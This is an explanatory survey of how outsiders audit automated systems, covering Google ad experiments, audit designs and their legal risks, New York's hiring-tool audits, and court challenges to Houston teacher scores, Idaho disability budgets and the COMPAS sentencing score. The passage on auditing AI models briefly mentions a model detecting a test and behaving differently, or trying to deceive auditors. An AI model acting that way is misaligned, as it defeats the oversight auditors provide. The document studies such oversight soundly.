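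The experiment, run in May 2014, used 1,000 browsers in 100 batches. AdFisher measured the difference between the groups by training a classifier on the ads shown to 900 browsers, then using it to predict the gender setting of the other 100 from their ads alone. The classifier was right 93% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing. To test whether chance could explain this, AdFisher checked how often the predictions matched shuffled gender labels at least as well. Even if labels are swapped only within a batch, there are about 10²⁴ possible arrangements, so the program tried a random sample of a million. The p-value was below 0.00005 after correction for the five gender experiments that the researchers ran.

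The classifier relied most on two ads for "$200k+" jobs, both from one career coaching service. Google showed them 1,852 times to the male group and 318 times to the female group. The more common of the two reached 402 browsers in the male group and 60 in the female group.

The other four gender experiments found no significant difference. One left out the job websites, and the other three took place in July, when the coaching service's ads had nearly disappeared. In the July experiment with the same design, the ads appeared only 48 times, always to male browsers. A test that counted only those ads, chosen because of the May result, might have been more sensitive than a classifier trained to detect any difference. The finding is solid only for one advertiser in one month.

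Another AdFisher result held up better. The researchers sent 500 browsers to websites about substance abuse, and afterwards 16% of the ads those browsers received were for a rehabilitation centre called Watershed. Browsers that had not visited the sites received none of its ads. The Ad Settings page, which was supposed to show users what Google had inferred about them, stayed blank for both groups. Three variations on the experiment also gave significant results. The researchers suspected that the centre was advertising to people who had already visited its website, but they could not confirm it.

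Datta and colleagues could not tell who was responsible for the difference in job ads. The advertiser might have asked for men, or Google's software might have learned that men clicked more often. Google's policies allowed ads to differ by gender, and the researchers thought it more likely that the company had lost control of a huge automated system than that it had broken those policies. They presented the results as a starting point for investigators with internal access.

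### Five ways to audit a platform

*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) borrowed the word "audit" from studies of housing discrimination. In the 1970s, economists at the US housing department developed tests in which people posed as home seekers to see whether landlords treated them differently by race. These studies deceived landlords and wasted their time, but scholars accepted them because the evidence was important. The paper described five ways to run similar tests on an internet platform.

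| Design | What the researcher does | What it can show | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Reads the platform's code | The written rules, but often not how they behave on real data | Low if the code is public, but most platforms protect it as a trade secret |
| Noninvasive user audit | Surveys users or collects their records with consent | What real users encounter, but seldom why | Low |
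| Scraping audit | Sends a platform many automated requests | Patterns in public information, but without random assignment causes are hard to establish | High: may break the platform's terms of service and computer-crime law |
| Sock puppet audit | Runs programs that pose as users | Whether a chosen trait causes different treatment | High: the same risks, and the platform may say that fake data harmed it |
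| Crowdsourced audit | Pays or recruits people to act as testers | Much the same as sock puppets | Lower, because real people are using the site |

By these definitions AdFisher was a sock puppet audit, and Sweeney's study was closest to a scraping audit.

The main legal danger was the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a federal crime to access a computer without authorisation. A website's owner could arguably define authorisation in the terms of service, which often forbid automated requests and false accounts. In 2013 a court sentenced Andrew Auernheimer to three and a half years in prison for downloading data from a public AT&T website. An appeals court overturned the conviction in 2014 because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong state. Sandvig and colleagues thought crowdsourcing was the most promising design, partly because of this law. They also found it absurd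 that a researcher could apparently hire a person to do something that would be illegal to program a computer to do.

They did not expect disclosure of code to replace audits. Disclosure had a precedent in air travel. American Airlines owned SABRE, the reservation system that many travel agents used, and had arranged the search results to favour its own flights. In 1984 regulators required such systems to reveal, on request, how they ranked flights and how they weighted each criterion. But modern platforms are harder to understand. Reddit had published much of its ranking code, and expert programmers still argued in public about what one part of it did. Some tried to settle the matter by running data through the code, which is itself a kind of audit.

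Sandvig and colleagues therefore called for "regulation toward auditability", including an exception to the computer-crime law for audits in the public interest. Platforms had little reason to object to the cost of such audits, since AdFisher's 21 experiments used 17,370 simulated users and cost advertisers about $400 in total.

### Reverse engineering by journalists

Reporters were using similar methods. Nicholas Diakopoulos, a scholar of computational journalism, described them in *Algorithmic Accountability Reporting*, a February 2014 report from the Tow Center at Columbia University's journalism school. He expected little from disclosure because companies protect trade secrets, people could game a disclosed system, and code is complex. Reporters could instead reverse-engineer a system by studying how its outputs change with its inputs.

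How much reporters can learn about an algorithm depends on whether they can see its inputs and outputs. If they control the inputs, they can change one at a time. *The Wall Street Journal* did this in 2012 with the website of the office supplier Staples, which charged $15.79 for a stapler in some places and $14.29 in others. Reporters simulated visits from postcodes across the United States and found that the lower price usually appeared near a competitor's shop. Areas that got the discount also tended to have higher incomes. If reporters see only the outputs, they have to find the inputs some other way. ProPublica asked readers to forward emails from the 2012 presidential campaigns and answer questions about themselves, then looked for connections between readers' answers and the emails they received.

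In *Algorithmic Accountability*, a journal article that followed the report, Diakopoulos analysed five investigations of this kind. He later wrote about algorithms as a news beat of their own, and in *The Algorithms Beat* he singled out ProPublica's 2016 study of criminal risk scores as especially striking.

### What a test from outside can miss

The main criticism of outside audits came from other computer scientists and lawyers who wanted automated decisions to be accountable. Kroll, Huey and colleagues argued in *Accountable Algorithms* (2016) that white-box testing, where the tester can see the program's structure, is stronger than black-box testing because it includes every test an outsider could run and also helps the tester choose which ones to run. Suppose a loan program has a special rule for one postcode. An outsider could submit 10,000 applications without ever using that postcode,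 while someone who can read the code will see the rule and can confirm what it does with one test.

Kroll and colleagues identified two further limits. A black-box test reveals little about untested inputs, even ones that differ only slightly from those tested, or about why the program treated two inputs differently. The program might contain a special rule for one of them, or they might fall on either side of an ordinary cut-off. AdFisher's designers acknowledged that it had both limits. They could not identify the mechanism, and they did not claim that real users would see the same difference.

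There was also a legal objection, based on *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city of New Haven had discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because candidates from racial minorities passed at about half the rate of white candidates. The Supreme Court ruled against the city, holding that an employer could not take such a step because of race without strong evidence that keeping the results would make it liable for disparate impact. Kroll and colleagues inferred that an organisation that finds a biased result after the fact may not be free to correct it. They recommended building fairness and proof of correct operation into the software from the start, partly with cryptography. However, *Ricci* is more a reason to audit early than a reason not to audit, because the Court did not object to the city's efforts to make the exam fair before anyone took it.

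Auditors can answer that they have no choice but to use black-box methods. Most algorithms of concern are proprietary, as Northeastern University's *Towards Methodologies and Tools for Conducting Algorithm Audits* points out, and can be redesigned only if their owners agree or the law compels them. Auditors also claim less than the criticism implies. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of published audits, treats auditing as a diagnostic tool within a larger effort. And reading the code may not reveal discrimination that appears only when the program runs on particular data, a point Kroll and colleagues accepted, at least for machine learning.

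Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether an audit is meant to find unequal treatment or rule it out. One well-run experiment can show that a system treats two groups differently. A company that wants to prove its system fair needs more than a clean audit, because no number of experiments can show that the system never treats groups differently.

### Legal protection and access to data

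In 2016 Sandvig, three other researchers and a media company challenged the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in court. Some of the researchers wanted to create fake job seekers and employers on hiring websites to test for discrimination. The plaintiffs argued that prosecuting them for breaking the sites' terms would violate the First Amendment. In March 2020, in *Sandvig v. Barr*, a federal judge in Washington held that breaking a consumer website's terms is not a crime under the Act. Because the planned research was therefore lawful under the Act, he dismissed the case without ruling on the First Amendment. The Supreme Court also read the Act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), but it did not fully settle when a written policy can limit access.

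Sandvig also helped carry out a sock puppet audit, *Auditing Race and Gender Discrimination in Online Housing Markets* (Asplund, Eslami and colleagues, 2020). The researchers built browsing profiles typical of particular demographic groups. They found that the housing ads shown to the profiles differed by race, and that the properties websites recommended differed by gender.

A platform can obstruct an audit even if prosecutors do not act. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political ads using data from volunteers' browsers.

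The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right of access to data, not just a defence against prosecution. This right applies to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers vetted by a national regulator can request internal data to study "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content, under detailed rules that took effect in October 2025. A separate provision covers public data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The Commission objected, among other things, that X's terms of service prohibited scraping, the kind of term that had put American auditors at risk of prosecution.

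### New York City's bias audits

New York City went further and made audits compulsory. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that scores or screens candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool in advance.

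The auditor's main task is to calculate an impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, the ratio for women is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. Sweeney made the same kind of comparison with ads. The city requires the ratio for sex, race and ethnicity, but not for age or disability. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and still comply with this law, although other discrimination laws apply.

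For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that replace or substantially assist a human decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is ignoring the law, has decided that it does not apply, or uses no such software.

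The state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, examined the city's enforcement in an audit published in December 2025. The responsible department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years. Candidates seldom know that software has scored them, so the low number is unsurprising. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one violation. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

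### Access to AI models

The dispute over black-box testing resumed when auditors turned to large AI models. A language model accepts almost any text, so testers can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words and word fragments), there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts.

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued that auditors need to see inside the models they audit. With access to a model's weights, auditors can calculate which changes to a prompt are most likely to cause a harmful answer instead of guessing. They can also train the model a little further to check for dangerous abilities that its safety training merely suppressed. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to have documents about the training data and the company's own tests. A company could limit the risk of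 leaks by letting auditors work on its premises or through a secure connection.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. It works for any type of model, carries less risk than stronger forms of access, and provides evidence about the particular system being audited. The paper's claim that the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice is too strong. Datta and colleagues had already warned that Google might notice many simulated users at one IP address and treat them differently, and a model that can detect a test could also behave differently during it.

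Later proposals deal with the legal and practical terms of access. Shayne Longpre and colleagues, in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), asked AI companies to protect good-faith researchers from legal action and to accept standardised reports of flaws. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four levels of assurance, ranging from an audit of a system over a limited period to continuous verification designed to work even if the company or its model tries to deceive the auditor. The highest level would require far more access than the researchers who tested Google's ads had.

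## Teacher scores in Houston and due process in court

Outside auditors could show that a system treated groups unequally, but they could not hold its operator accountable. Schoolteachers in Houston, Texas, could sue their employer under the Fourteenth Amendment because it was a public body. It had begun using a private company's secret scores to decide which teachers kept their jobs.

### What a value-added score measures

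A value-added score is meant to separate what a teacher contributed to test results from what the pupils already knew. A statistical model predicts each pupil's result from earlier tests, and the teacher's score is the average difference between the actual results and the predictions:

V = [(y₁ − p₁) + (y₂ − p₂) + … + (yₙ − pₙ)] / n

Here y is a pupil's result, p is the prediction and n is the number of pupils. If the model predicts an average of 70 for a class and the class averages 73, the teacher scores +3.

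Pupils also miss their predictions for reasons unrelated to teaching, such as illness or lucky guesses. These mostly cancel out among many pupils but not among a few. If one child scores 30 points below the prediction and the others score exactly as predicted, a teacher with ten pupils gets −3 and a teacher with 100 gets −0.3. More generally, if individual results typically stray from the predictions by 15 points, chance moves the average by about 15/√n. For a good teacher who really adds three points per pupil, that means:

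| Pupils | Typical chance error in the average | Chance that this teacher scores below zero |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 points | 27% |
| 25 | 3 points | 16% |
| 100 | 1.5 points | 2% |

Houston bought its scores from the software company SAS, whose system, EVAAS, compared the progress of a teacher's pupils with the statewide average. To allow for chance, the system divided each score by its standard error, the typical chance error shown in the table. A result below −2 was rated "well below", the lowest category, and a result from −1 up to 1 was rated "no detectable difference", the middle category. A teacher with 100 pupils and a score of −4 would therefore be rated "well below" (−4/1.5 = −2.7), while a teacher with nine pupils and the same score would be rated "no detectable difference" (−4/5 = −0.8).

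This protects teachers with small classes only if the standard error is right. Jesse Rothstein, a Berkeley economist who testified for the teachers, concluded that EVAAS made its scores look more precise than they were. If the software put the error for 25 pupils at 1.9 points instead of 3, a score of −4 divided by its error would be −2.1 instead of −1.3, and the teacher would drop from "below" to "well below". Rothstein also found that ratings varied widely from year to year, and that teachers with few pupils were overwhelmingly rated in the middle category. Audrey Amrein-Beardsley, the teachers' other expert, reported Rothstein's findings in the National Education Policy Center's *Houston Lawsuit Update, with Summary of Expert Witnesses’ Findings about the EVAAS*.

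### How Houston used the scores

The district introduced the scores in the 2011–12 school year. Pupils' test progress counted for half of a teacher's appraisal from 2012 to 2014 and for 30% in 2014–15. In 2012 the district made low value-added scores a ground for not renewing a teacher's contract. It also set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and judged principals partly on whether the district met it. Between 20% and 25% of those teachers left in each of the next few years, far fewer than the 85% the goal implied.

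Teachers received a general description of the method, a list of the pupils linked to them and the share of each pupil's instruction credited to them. Neither they nor the district could see the equations, the source code or most of the data, and the district never audited the scores. Rothstein saw the code under a strict protective order, on a laptop in the office of SAS's lawyer in San Francisco, but still could not reproduce the results.

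Even a teacher who found a mistake could not expect a prompt correction. The district explained that it would have to pay SAS to rerun the analysis for everyone, which could change every other teacher's score.

### The 2017 ruling

The Houston Federation of Teachers and several individual teachers sued in 2014. *Houston, We Have a Lawsuit* (Paige and Amrein-Beardsley, 2020) reports that similar challenges in federal court had failed until then. In May 2017 Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith ruled on the district's request to dismiss the case before trial, and he explained his reasoning in the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, 2017).

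Judge Smith first considered whether the teachers had a property interest in their jobs. Many Houston teachers had contracts that the district could end only for good cause, and others had a right to their jobs until their contracts expired. The district objected that nobody had lost a job through a termination hearing based on the scores. The union had identified twelve members whose contracts were at stake, but all had resigned, retired or moved to other posts before any such hearing. Smith answered that the teachers wanted an injunction, not damages, and that a realistic threat to their jobs was enough for that.

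He then considered what process the district owed them. A public employer in Texas must give a teacher the reason for dismissal in enough detail for the teacher to show any error in it. The closest precedent was *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration* (1982), about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over laboratory tests for cocaine. The laboratory had destroyed the urine samples, and an appeals court held that the controllers had a right to test them independently. Smith thought the teachers' position was worse in one respect, because drug testing was routine, while value-added scoring was new and academics still disagreed about it.

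The district replied that due process could not force SAS to reveal its trade secrets. Smith agreed, but held that those secrets did not entitle the district to violate its employees' rights. The proper remedy was to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". He also rejected the argument that a hearing officer might ignore the score, citing the district's own policies on removing teachers with low scores.

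The claim that survived was therefore narrow. It concerned whether teachers could check that SAS had calculated their scores correctly by its own method. Smith dismissed the three other claims:

- **No rational connection to good teaching.** The teachers argued that the scores were too biased and unstable to serve the district's purpose. The Constitution allows a government to use a blunt tool, however, and one of the teachers' experts had conceded that the scores were correlated with a teacher's effect on test results.
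- **Vagueness.** The teachers argued that they could not tell how to improve their scores. Smith held that a rule can be definite enough even if it is unfair or prone to error.
- **Equal protection.** The teachers said that supervisors had to bring their classroom ratings into line with the scores. Smith did not regard this as a classification of people, and thought it would pass the same lenient test if it were one.

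The ruling only allowed the surviving claim to go to trial, but no trial took place. The district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016. In October 2017 it settled, paying $237,000 in legal fees and agreeing to stop using "unverifiable" scores to fire teachers (Loewus (2017), in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers’ Union Over Value-Added Scores*). The ban applies only while a teacher cannot independently test or challenge the score, as the American Federation of Teachers' *Federal Suit Settlement* explains. The district could return to value-added scores if it found a vendor willing to disclose its method.

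### Idaho's disability budgets

In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, adults with developmental disabilities sued Idaho over a secret formula and got to see it. Medicaid paid for them to live at home or in the community instead of in an institution. Each year an assessor interviewed them, filled in a six-page form and entered the answers into a spreadsheet, which set their budget limits. The state had cut some budgets by as much as 40%, according to The National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*.

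When the plaintiffs' lawyer, Richard Eppink of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Idaho, asked how the state had calculated the figures, officials told him the method was a trade secret. He sued in January 2012. He told Stanley (2017), in *Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence Decisionmaking Highlighted In Idaho ACLU Case*, that within weeks the judge ordered the state to disclose the formula. A later partial settlement gave both participants and the public the right to inspect and copy the state's budgeting methods.

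The formula was simple. For one plaintiff, it started with a constant of $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation and made further adjustments of the same kind. The problem was the data behind those amounts, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016). The state started with 3,512 participants' records and discarded about 1,300 as plainly wrong. After further losses, including one record with a budget of $24 million, its software used only 733. The court put the loss at 66%, apparently leaving out the first discards, but the loss was 79% of the full set.

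Program officials estimated that the tool gave inadequate budgets to between 10% and 15% of participants. They knew it needed to be recalculated every year but had not done this. When state staff still reviewed the tool's figures, they raised 62% of the budgets they reconsidered. That may overstate the general error rate, since people with inadequate budgets had more reason to seek a review, but a reliable tool would be unlikely to need so many corrections.

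Judge B. Lynn Winmill held in March 2016 that the tool violated due process because its unreliability arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits. The Houston judge treated the quality of the scores as a separate question and applied a much more lenient test to it. The evidence also differed, since Idaho officials had admitted the tool's errors while the Houston school district defended its scores. Both rulings came from trial judges and do not bind other courts.

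Winmill ordered the state to produce plans to improve and regularly test the tool, and to define the "health and safety" standard that officials used in appeals. The state also had to let participants use the relevant parts of the assessment booklet as evidence. The booklet's publisher had objected that copying would cost it money and let people prepare their answers. Applying the *Mathews* balancing test, Winmill found the risk of wrong budgets more serious than these concerns, and suggested a protective order to limit the harm to the publisher.

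Disclosure alone would not have helped most participants. Many could not read the notices, and nearly 39% had no legal guardian or conservator. Hearing officers also had no power to change a budget. Winmill therefore also required the state to make sure each participant had a competent helper before it confirmed a cut.

The case supports Citron's argument that courts should spread the cost of expert analysis across everyone a faulty program affects. Eppink estimated that his side's investigation of the formula cost about $50,000. Few claimants could pay that alone, but divided among a class of about 4,000, it comes to about $12.50 each. The lawyers' time cost much more, and Winmill awarded the plaintiffs just over $400,000 in fees.

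### Crawford and Schultz, and O'Neil

Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, and the law professor Jason Schultz wanted similar protections against private companies. *Big Data and Due Process* (Crawford and Schultz, 2014) proposed "procedural data due process", a system of regulation modelled on people's rights in court. It would let people learn what a company had concluded about them, review and contest the evidence, and appeal.

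Crawford and Schultz were concerned about what they called predictive privacy harms. In 2012 reporters revealed that the retailer Target was predicting which customers were pregnant from what they bought. Target had never collected information about pregnancies, so rules on notice and consent when data is collected did not apply. Crawford and Schultz also imagined a landlord who, instead of publishing a discriminatory advertisement, uses predictions to choose who sees an ordinary one.

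The two court cases support their emphasis on contesting the process, but also show that access to one's own data may achieve little. A Houston teacher with perfect records of her own pupils could not have verified her score, because it also depended on other teachers' pupils. The teachers and the Idaho plaintiffs each had a particular decision to challenge, but a Target customer who never sees an advertisement may not know that anyone has made a decision, so a right to a hearing is of little use to her unless a regulator or an auditor finds the practice first.

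O'Neil made teacher scores one of the main examples in *Weapons of Math Destruction*, whose title is her term for models that are opaque, operate on a large scale and do damage. The book opens with Sarah Wysocki, a teacher in Washington, D.C., who lost her job in 2011 because of a low value-added score despite praise from her principal and pupils' parents. Wysocki suspected that someone had inflated her pupils' test scores the year before, which would have made their predicted results too high. O'Neil also described Tim Clifford, a New York teacher whose score rose from 6 to 96 out of 100 in a year, although he had not changed how he taught.

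The Houston case supports what O'Neil wrote about opacity, since even the teachers' employer could not see how the scores were calculated. Both cases also support her complaint that institutions rarely check whether such models are right. Her suggestion that the scores are little better than random is harder to defend. Clifford's case is extreme, and the Houston teachers' own expert made a concession that implies the scores contained some information. Even so, a score can be informative on average but too noisy to justify dismissing one person. Idaho's tool seriously harmed a few thousand people in one state, so models that operate on a smaller scale than O'Neil had in mind can deserve the same scrutiny.

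### Why the argument stalls against private firms

The teachers won nothing from SAS, which was not a defendant, kept its code secret and remained free to sell the scores elsewhere. Due process applied only to the school district, which could comply by no longer using the product. A private school could have dismissed teachers over the same scores, leaving them with only their contracts and employment law to rely on.

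Even against a public body, a plaintiff must have an interest that the Constitution protects. The Houston opinion cites *Trout v. Knox County Board of Education* (2016), in which a Tennessee court held that teachers had no property interest in performance bonuses. It also cites *State v. Loomis*, in which a criminal sentence put the defendant's liberty at stake. Without new regulation such as Crawford and Schultz proposed, the constitutional argument can affect a private vendor only indirectly, when its public customers demand terms that let them explain their decisions.

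### Idaho in contempt

In Idaho, a vendor refused such a demand. The state settled in 2016 and agreed to replace its budget tool, with a target date of 2019. It chose the SIS-A, an assessment published by the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities. In 2021 the plaintiffs asked for the user's manual. The state was willing to share it, but the publisher refused.

In 2023 Magistrate Judge Candy Dale ruled that withholding the manual from participants throughout the process, including appeals, was "antithetical to principles of due process", as the ACLU of Idaho reported. The court upheld her decision in March 2024. The publisher then stopped working with Idaho, and the state had to start again.

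On March 31, 2025, Winmill held the state in contempt for missing a June 2022 deadline (U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025)). He faulted the state for postponing the new system on its own authority instead of asking the court for more time. He did not blame it for choosing SIS-A, because the plaintiffs' own lawyers had belonged to the group that compared the candidate tools and nobody had foreseen a dispute over the manual. Winmill ordered the state to pay the plaintiffs' lawyers for a year of monitoring, and remarked that federal courts are not at their best when supervising reforms of this kind. During the delay, participants could keep their budgets from before the disputed tool if those were higher, which limited the harm.

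Ari Waldman, a law professor, argued that procedural remedies would fail because organisations adapt them to their own ends. *Power, Process, and Automated Decision-Making* (Waldman, 2019) proposed independent tests of whether automated systems meet substantive standards, and a ban on systems that fail. His criticism fits Houston fairly well, because the teachers' objections to the quality of the scores failed in court. Idaho is a partial counterexample, because a due process claim there led a court to order regular testing. But the system has been slow to change. In November 2025, more than nine years after Winmill struck down the formula, the ACLU of Idaho still reported on its *K.W. v. Armstrong* page that the state had not put a fair replacement into use.

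## Risk scores in criminal sentencing

In July 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Eric Loomis's challenge to COMPAS, a commercial risk score, and allowed judges to go on consulting it. Criminal sentencing had seemed a more promising place than Houston's schools to challenge a secret score, because prison plainly takes away liberty. Seven weeks before the ruling, journalists at ProPublica had published evidence that COMPAS made different mistakes about Black and white defendants.

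### How COMPAS reached the courtroom

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, was developed by Northpointe, which later renamed itself equivant. According to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, it uses 137 questions that defendants answer or officials fill in from criminal records. It gives separate scores from 1 to 10 for the risk of pretrial misconduct, any new crime and violent crime. Northpointe calls scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The COMPAS report also lists needs such as housing and drug treatment.

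The score describes a group of people with similar histories, not the particular defendant. Wisconsin's corrections department warned its staff that, as a result, a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a record of failing on supervision will get a medium or high violence score even if he has never committed a violent offence.

Probation and parole officers used risk assessment tools to plan supervision and treatment before judges used them in sentencing. Wisconsin's corrections department adopted the COMPAS tool statewide in 2012. By 2016, Kentucky required judges to consider a risk assessment at sentencing, and several other states permitted it. Supporters hoped to identify low-risk people who could safely stay out of prison.

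Evidence of COMPAS's accuracy was mixed. Researchers often test a risk score by pairing people who reoffended with people who did not, and measuring how often the reoffender had the higher score. Chance would give 50%, and the conventional standard is 70%. A 2010 study for California's prison service found that the general COMPAS score just met this standard and the violence score did not. In 2007, reviewers for the same service had found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among its prisoners. Nobody had completed a study of COMPAS's accuracy in Wisconsin.

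### State v. Loomis

Prosecutors charged Loomis with five offences over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and said he had only driven the car afterwards. He pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, under an agreement that let the judge consider the dropped charges. His presentence report put him at high risk on all three COMPAS scales. It also warned that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone should go to prison or how severe the sentence should be. The judge nonetheless cited the risk assessment, along with Loomis's record and the seriousness of the crime, when he ruled out probation. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

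In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing on three due process grounds. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley, writing for the court, rejected all three.

Loomis mainly argued that defendants have a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and that he could not check his score because Northpointe treated its weights as a trade secret. In *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), the US Supreme Court had found a due process violation where a death sentence rested partly on a report the defence had not seen. Bradley replied that Loomis had seen his report. It listed 21 questions and answers about his criminal history, including twelve arrests, and he could have corrected any wrong answers. The sentencing judge knew no more about the formula than Loomis did.

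Loomis also argued that he had a right to an individualized sentence, and that a prediction about a group could not provide one. Bradley agreed that this would be a problem if the score decided the sentence. But she thought that a score used as one factor among several gave the judge more information, which the judge could disregard. The corrections department expected its own staff to disagree with the score in about 10% of cases.

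Loomis's remaining objection was to the use of sex. Because of the trade secret, the two sides could not agree on how COMPAS used it. Loomis contended that being male counted as a risk factor. The state believed that the program scored everyone alike and then compared men with men and women with women. Bradley held that either method would make the scores more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his sex. ProPublica's figures from Florida give her some support on accuracy. There, 61% of men with a high score reoffended within two years but only 48% of women, so the same score overstated women's risk relative to men's. Northpointe sold a separate test for women, which the Florida county did not use. But accuracy does not settle whether the practice is constitutional. In 1976 the US Supreme Court had struck down an Oklahoma law on equal protection grounds because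 it set a higher drinking age for men, despite statistics offered in its defence. Loomis, however, had not made an equal protection claim.

The opinion is weakest where it addresses accuracy. *How to Argue with an Algorithm* (Washington 2017) points out that the court considered the data entered into the program but ignored how the program used them. Even if a defendant's answers are all correct, the score can be wrong because the weights are wrong or the comparison group is unsuitable. Loomis's expert witness had testified that the court did not know whether COMPAS was comparing Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. Ten months later, the federal judge in Houston was much more concerned about a calculation that could not be checked.

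Bradley restricted how judges may use the score. They may not use it to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision. They must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. They may use the score to help set the conditions of supervision, or to divert low-risk offenders from prison. Allowing diversion is hard to reconcile with the ban on using the score to determine who goes to prison, since a judge who diverts someone because of a low score has used it to help decide whether to imprison him.

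The court also required every presentence report with a COMPAS score to warn the judge that:

- the vendor has refused, on grounds of trade secrecy, to reveal how it weighs the factors or calculates the scores;
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals;
- some studies have raised the question of whether the scores disproportionately classify minority offenders as higher risk;
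- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin, and it needs constant monitoring as populations change;
- Northpointe designed it for corrections departments, not for sentencing.

A comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, *State v. Loomis* (2017), predicted that these warnings would change little. They tell judges to be sceptical but not how sceptical to be, and a judge who doesn't know how large a score's errors are can't know how much to discount it. People also tend to stay close to the first figure they see, even when they know it is unreliable. The comment suggested excluding assessments whose method is secret, or limiting their use until researchers had studied them further.

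The court struggled to understand COMPAS. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and got few answers. The court had turned down Northpointe's offer to file a brief, though Abrahamson wrote that it "needed all the help it could get."

The case was easier for the state because the sentencing judge said afterwards that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and Loomis's lawyer conceded that the other factors could support it. Bradley concluded that the judge had given the score little or no weight. A defendant whose sentence depended on the score would have a better claim, but proving it would be difficult, because the main evidence of what influenced a judge is the judge's own explanation. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in 2017.

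### Wexler on trade secrets

Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York, had the problem that the Loomis court overlooked. Rebecca Wexler, then a criminal defence lawyer at the Legal Aid Society, described his case in *Code of Silence* (Washington Monthly, 2017). Rodríguez had committed no disciplinary offence in ten years, but in July 2016 the parole board refused to release him, citing his high COMPAS score for prison misconduct. He found that the evaluator had mistakenly answered "yes" to Question 19 of his assessment, "Does this person appear to have notable disciplinary issues?"

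Rodríguez could see the wrong answer, but he could not tell whether it mattered without knowing its weight, so he compared his results with those of other prisoners. One had the same answers except on question 19. Another prisoner's score fell from 8 to 1 when he was reassessed with that answer changed to "no". This is informal evidence from a few people, but it is hard to explain if question 19 carries little weight. A prison official agreed in writing that Rodríguez's answer should change, but nobody changed it, and he won parole in January 2017 with the wrong score still on file.

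Wexler developed the legal argument in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets*, which she circulated in 2017 and the *Stanford Law Review* published in 2018. She wanted courts and legislatures to abolish the trade secret privilege in criminal cases. This privilege lets the owner of a secret refuse to produce it as evidence. To overcome it, a defendant must often convince the judge that the evidence could be necessary to his case, which is difficult when he has not seen it. She argued that judges could instead issue protective orders, which let the defence examine the secret but forbid using or sharing it for any other purpose.

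Part of her argument was historical. As Pamela Samuelson explained in a review of the article for Jotwell, courts at first recognised no such privilege. In the early twentieth century the evidence scholar John Wigmore argued for one in civil lawsuits, while Judge Learned Hand opposed it because he put finding the truth first. Wigmore's view eventually prevailed. California extended the privilege to criminal cases in 1991, but only to keep secrets from the public. According to Samuelson, no appeals court used it to withhold secrets from a defendant until 2015, when a California court refused Martell Chubbs, who was accused of murder, the source code of a program that had analysed evidence against him. The difference between civil and criminal cases matters because businesses that sue each other are often competitors, whereas a criminal defendant is unlikely to compete with the software's developer.

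Developers reply that disclosure would destroy the incentive to invest. The maker of TrueAllele, a program that analyses mixed DNA samples, told courts that rivals could copy its code and put it out of business. But the makers of STRmix, its main competitor, let defence teams inspect their code under a protective order and still claimed 54% of the American market. Natalie Ram's *Innovating Criminal Justice* argues that good forensic tools do not depend on secrecy, and she has suggested prizes and grants as other ways to pay for them.

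A better objection is that protective orders can fail. In a small industry, the defence's expert may work for a competitor, and a leak cannot be undone. Wexler acknowledged this risk but thought it unfair to make defendants bear it, because a company can sue anyone who steals its secret. Inspection can also reveal things that no other evidence would. After a federal judge ordered New York City to show one defendant the code of its own DNA program, the defendant's experts found an undisclosed function that was likely to help prosecutors.

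Members of Congress have twice proposed Wexler's rule in versions of the Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act, according to Wexler's curriculum vitae (2025).

### ProPublica's test in Broward County

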